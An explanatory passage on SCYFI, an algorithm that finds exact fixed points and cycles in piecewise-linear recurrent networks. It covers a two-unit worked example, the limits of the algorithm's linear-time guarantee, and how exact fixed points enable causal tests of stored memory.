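| + + | (0.67, 0.67) | Yes | Unstable fixed point |
| + − | (2, −2) | Yes | Stable fixed point |
| − + | (−2, 2) | Yes | Stable fixed point |
| − − | (2, 2) | No | No fixed point |

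This network has exactly two stable fixed points, which can be established without recording its internal state. The usual search by gradient descent finds only approximate fixed points.

Checking every combination of signs soon becomes impossible, since 100 units have about $10^{30}$ of them. Eisenmann and colleagues' algorithm, SCYFI, starts from a random combination and solves for the fixed point. If the solution has different signs, it tries those signs next. Starting from "− −" in the example, it gets (2, 2), so it tries "+ +" and finds the unstable point. The same approach finds repeating cycles. In a network trained on the voltage of a rodent neuron, SCYFI found a stable cycle of 39 steps that corresponded to the neuron's spiking.

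Each point that SCYFI finds is exact, but the search may miss others, and a researcher can't tell from the results alone whether the list is complete. The search was fast in its developers' tests, but the proof that it takes at most linear time holds only under conditions that include $\lVert A\rVert + \lVert W\rVert < 1$. That condition makes any two states move closer together at every step, so such a network has only one fixed point and no other cycles. The guarantee therefore excludes every network with several stable states, the kind that matters for persistent memory.

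The same inequality can also rule a mechanism out. If a network satisfies it, the influence of its starting state must fade under any sequence of inputs, even if its recorded activity looks persistent. Brain recordings rarely permit such a firm conclusion.

Finding stable states in a network does not show that the network uses them, because some fixed points may play no part in the task, as in Ceni and colleagues' hand-built network. Knowing the exact fixed points makes a precise test possible, because the experimenter then knows where to move the state. In the two-unit example, moving it from (2, −2) to (−2, 2) reverses the stored bit without creating a combination of values that the network would not normally produce. If a larger network's output depends on that bit, the same move should change the output to match.
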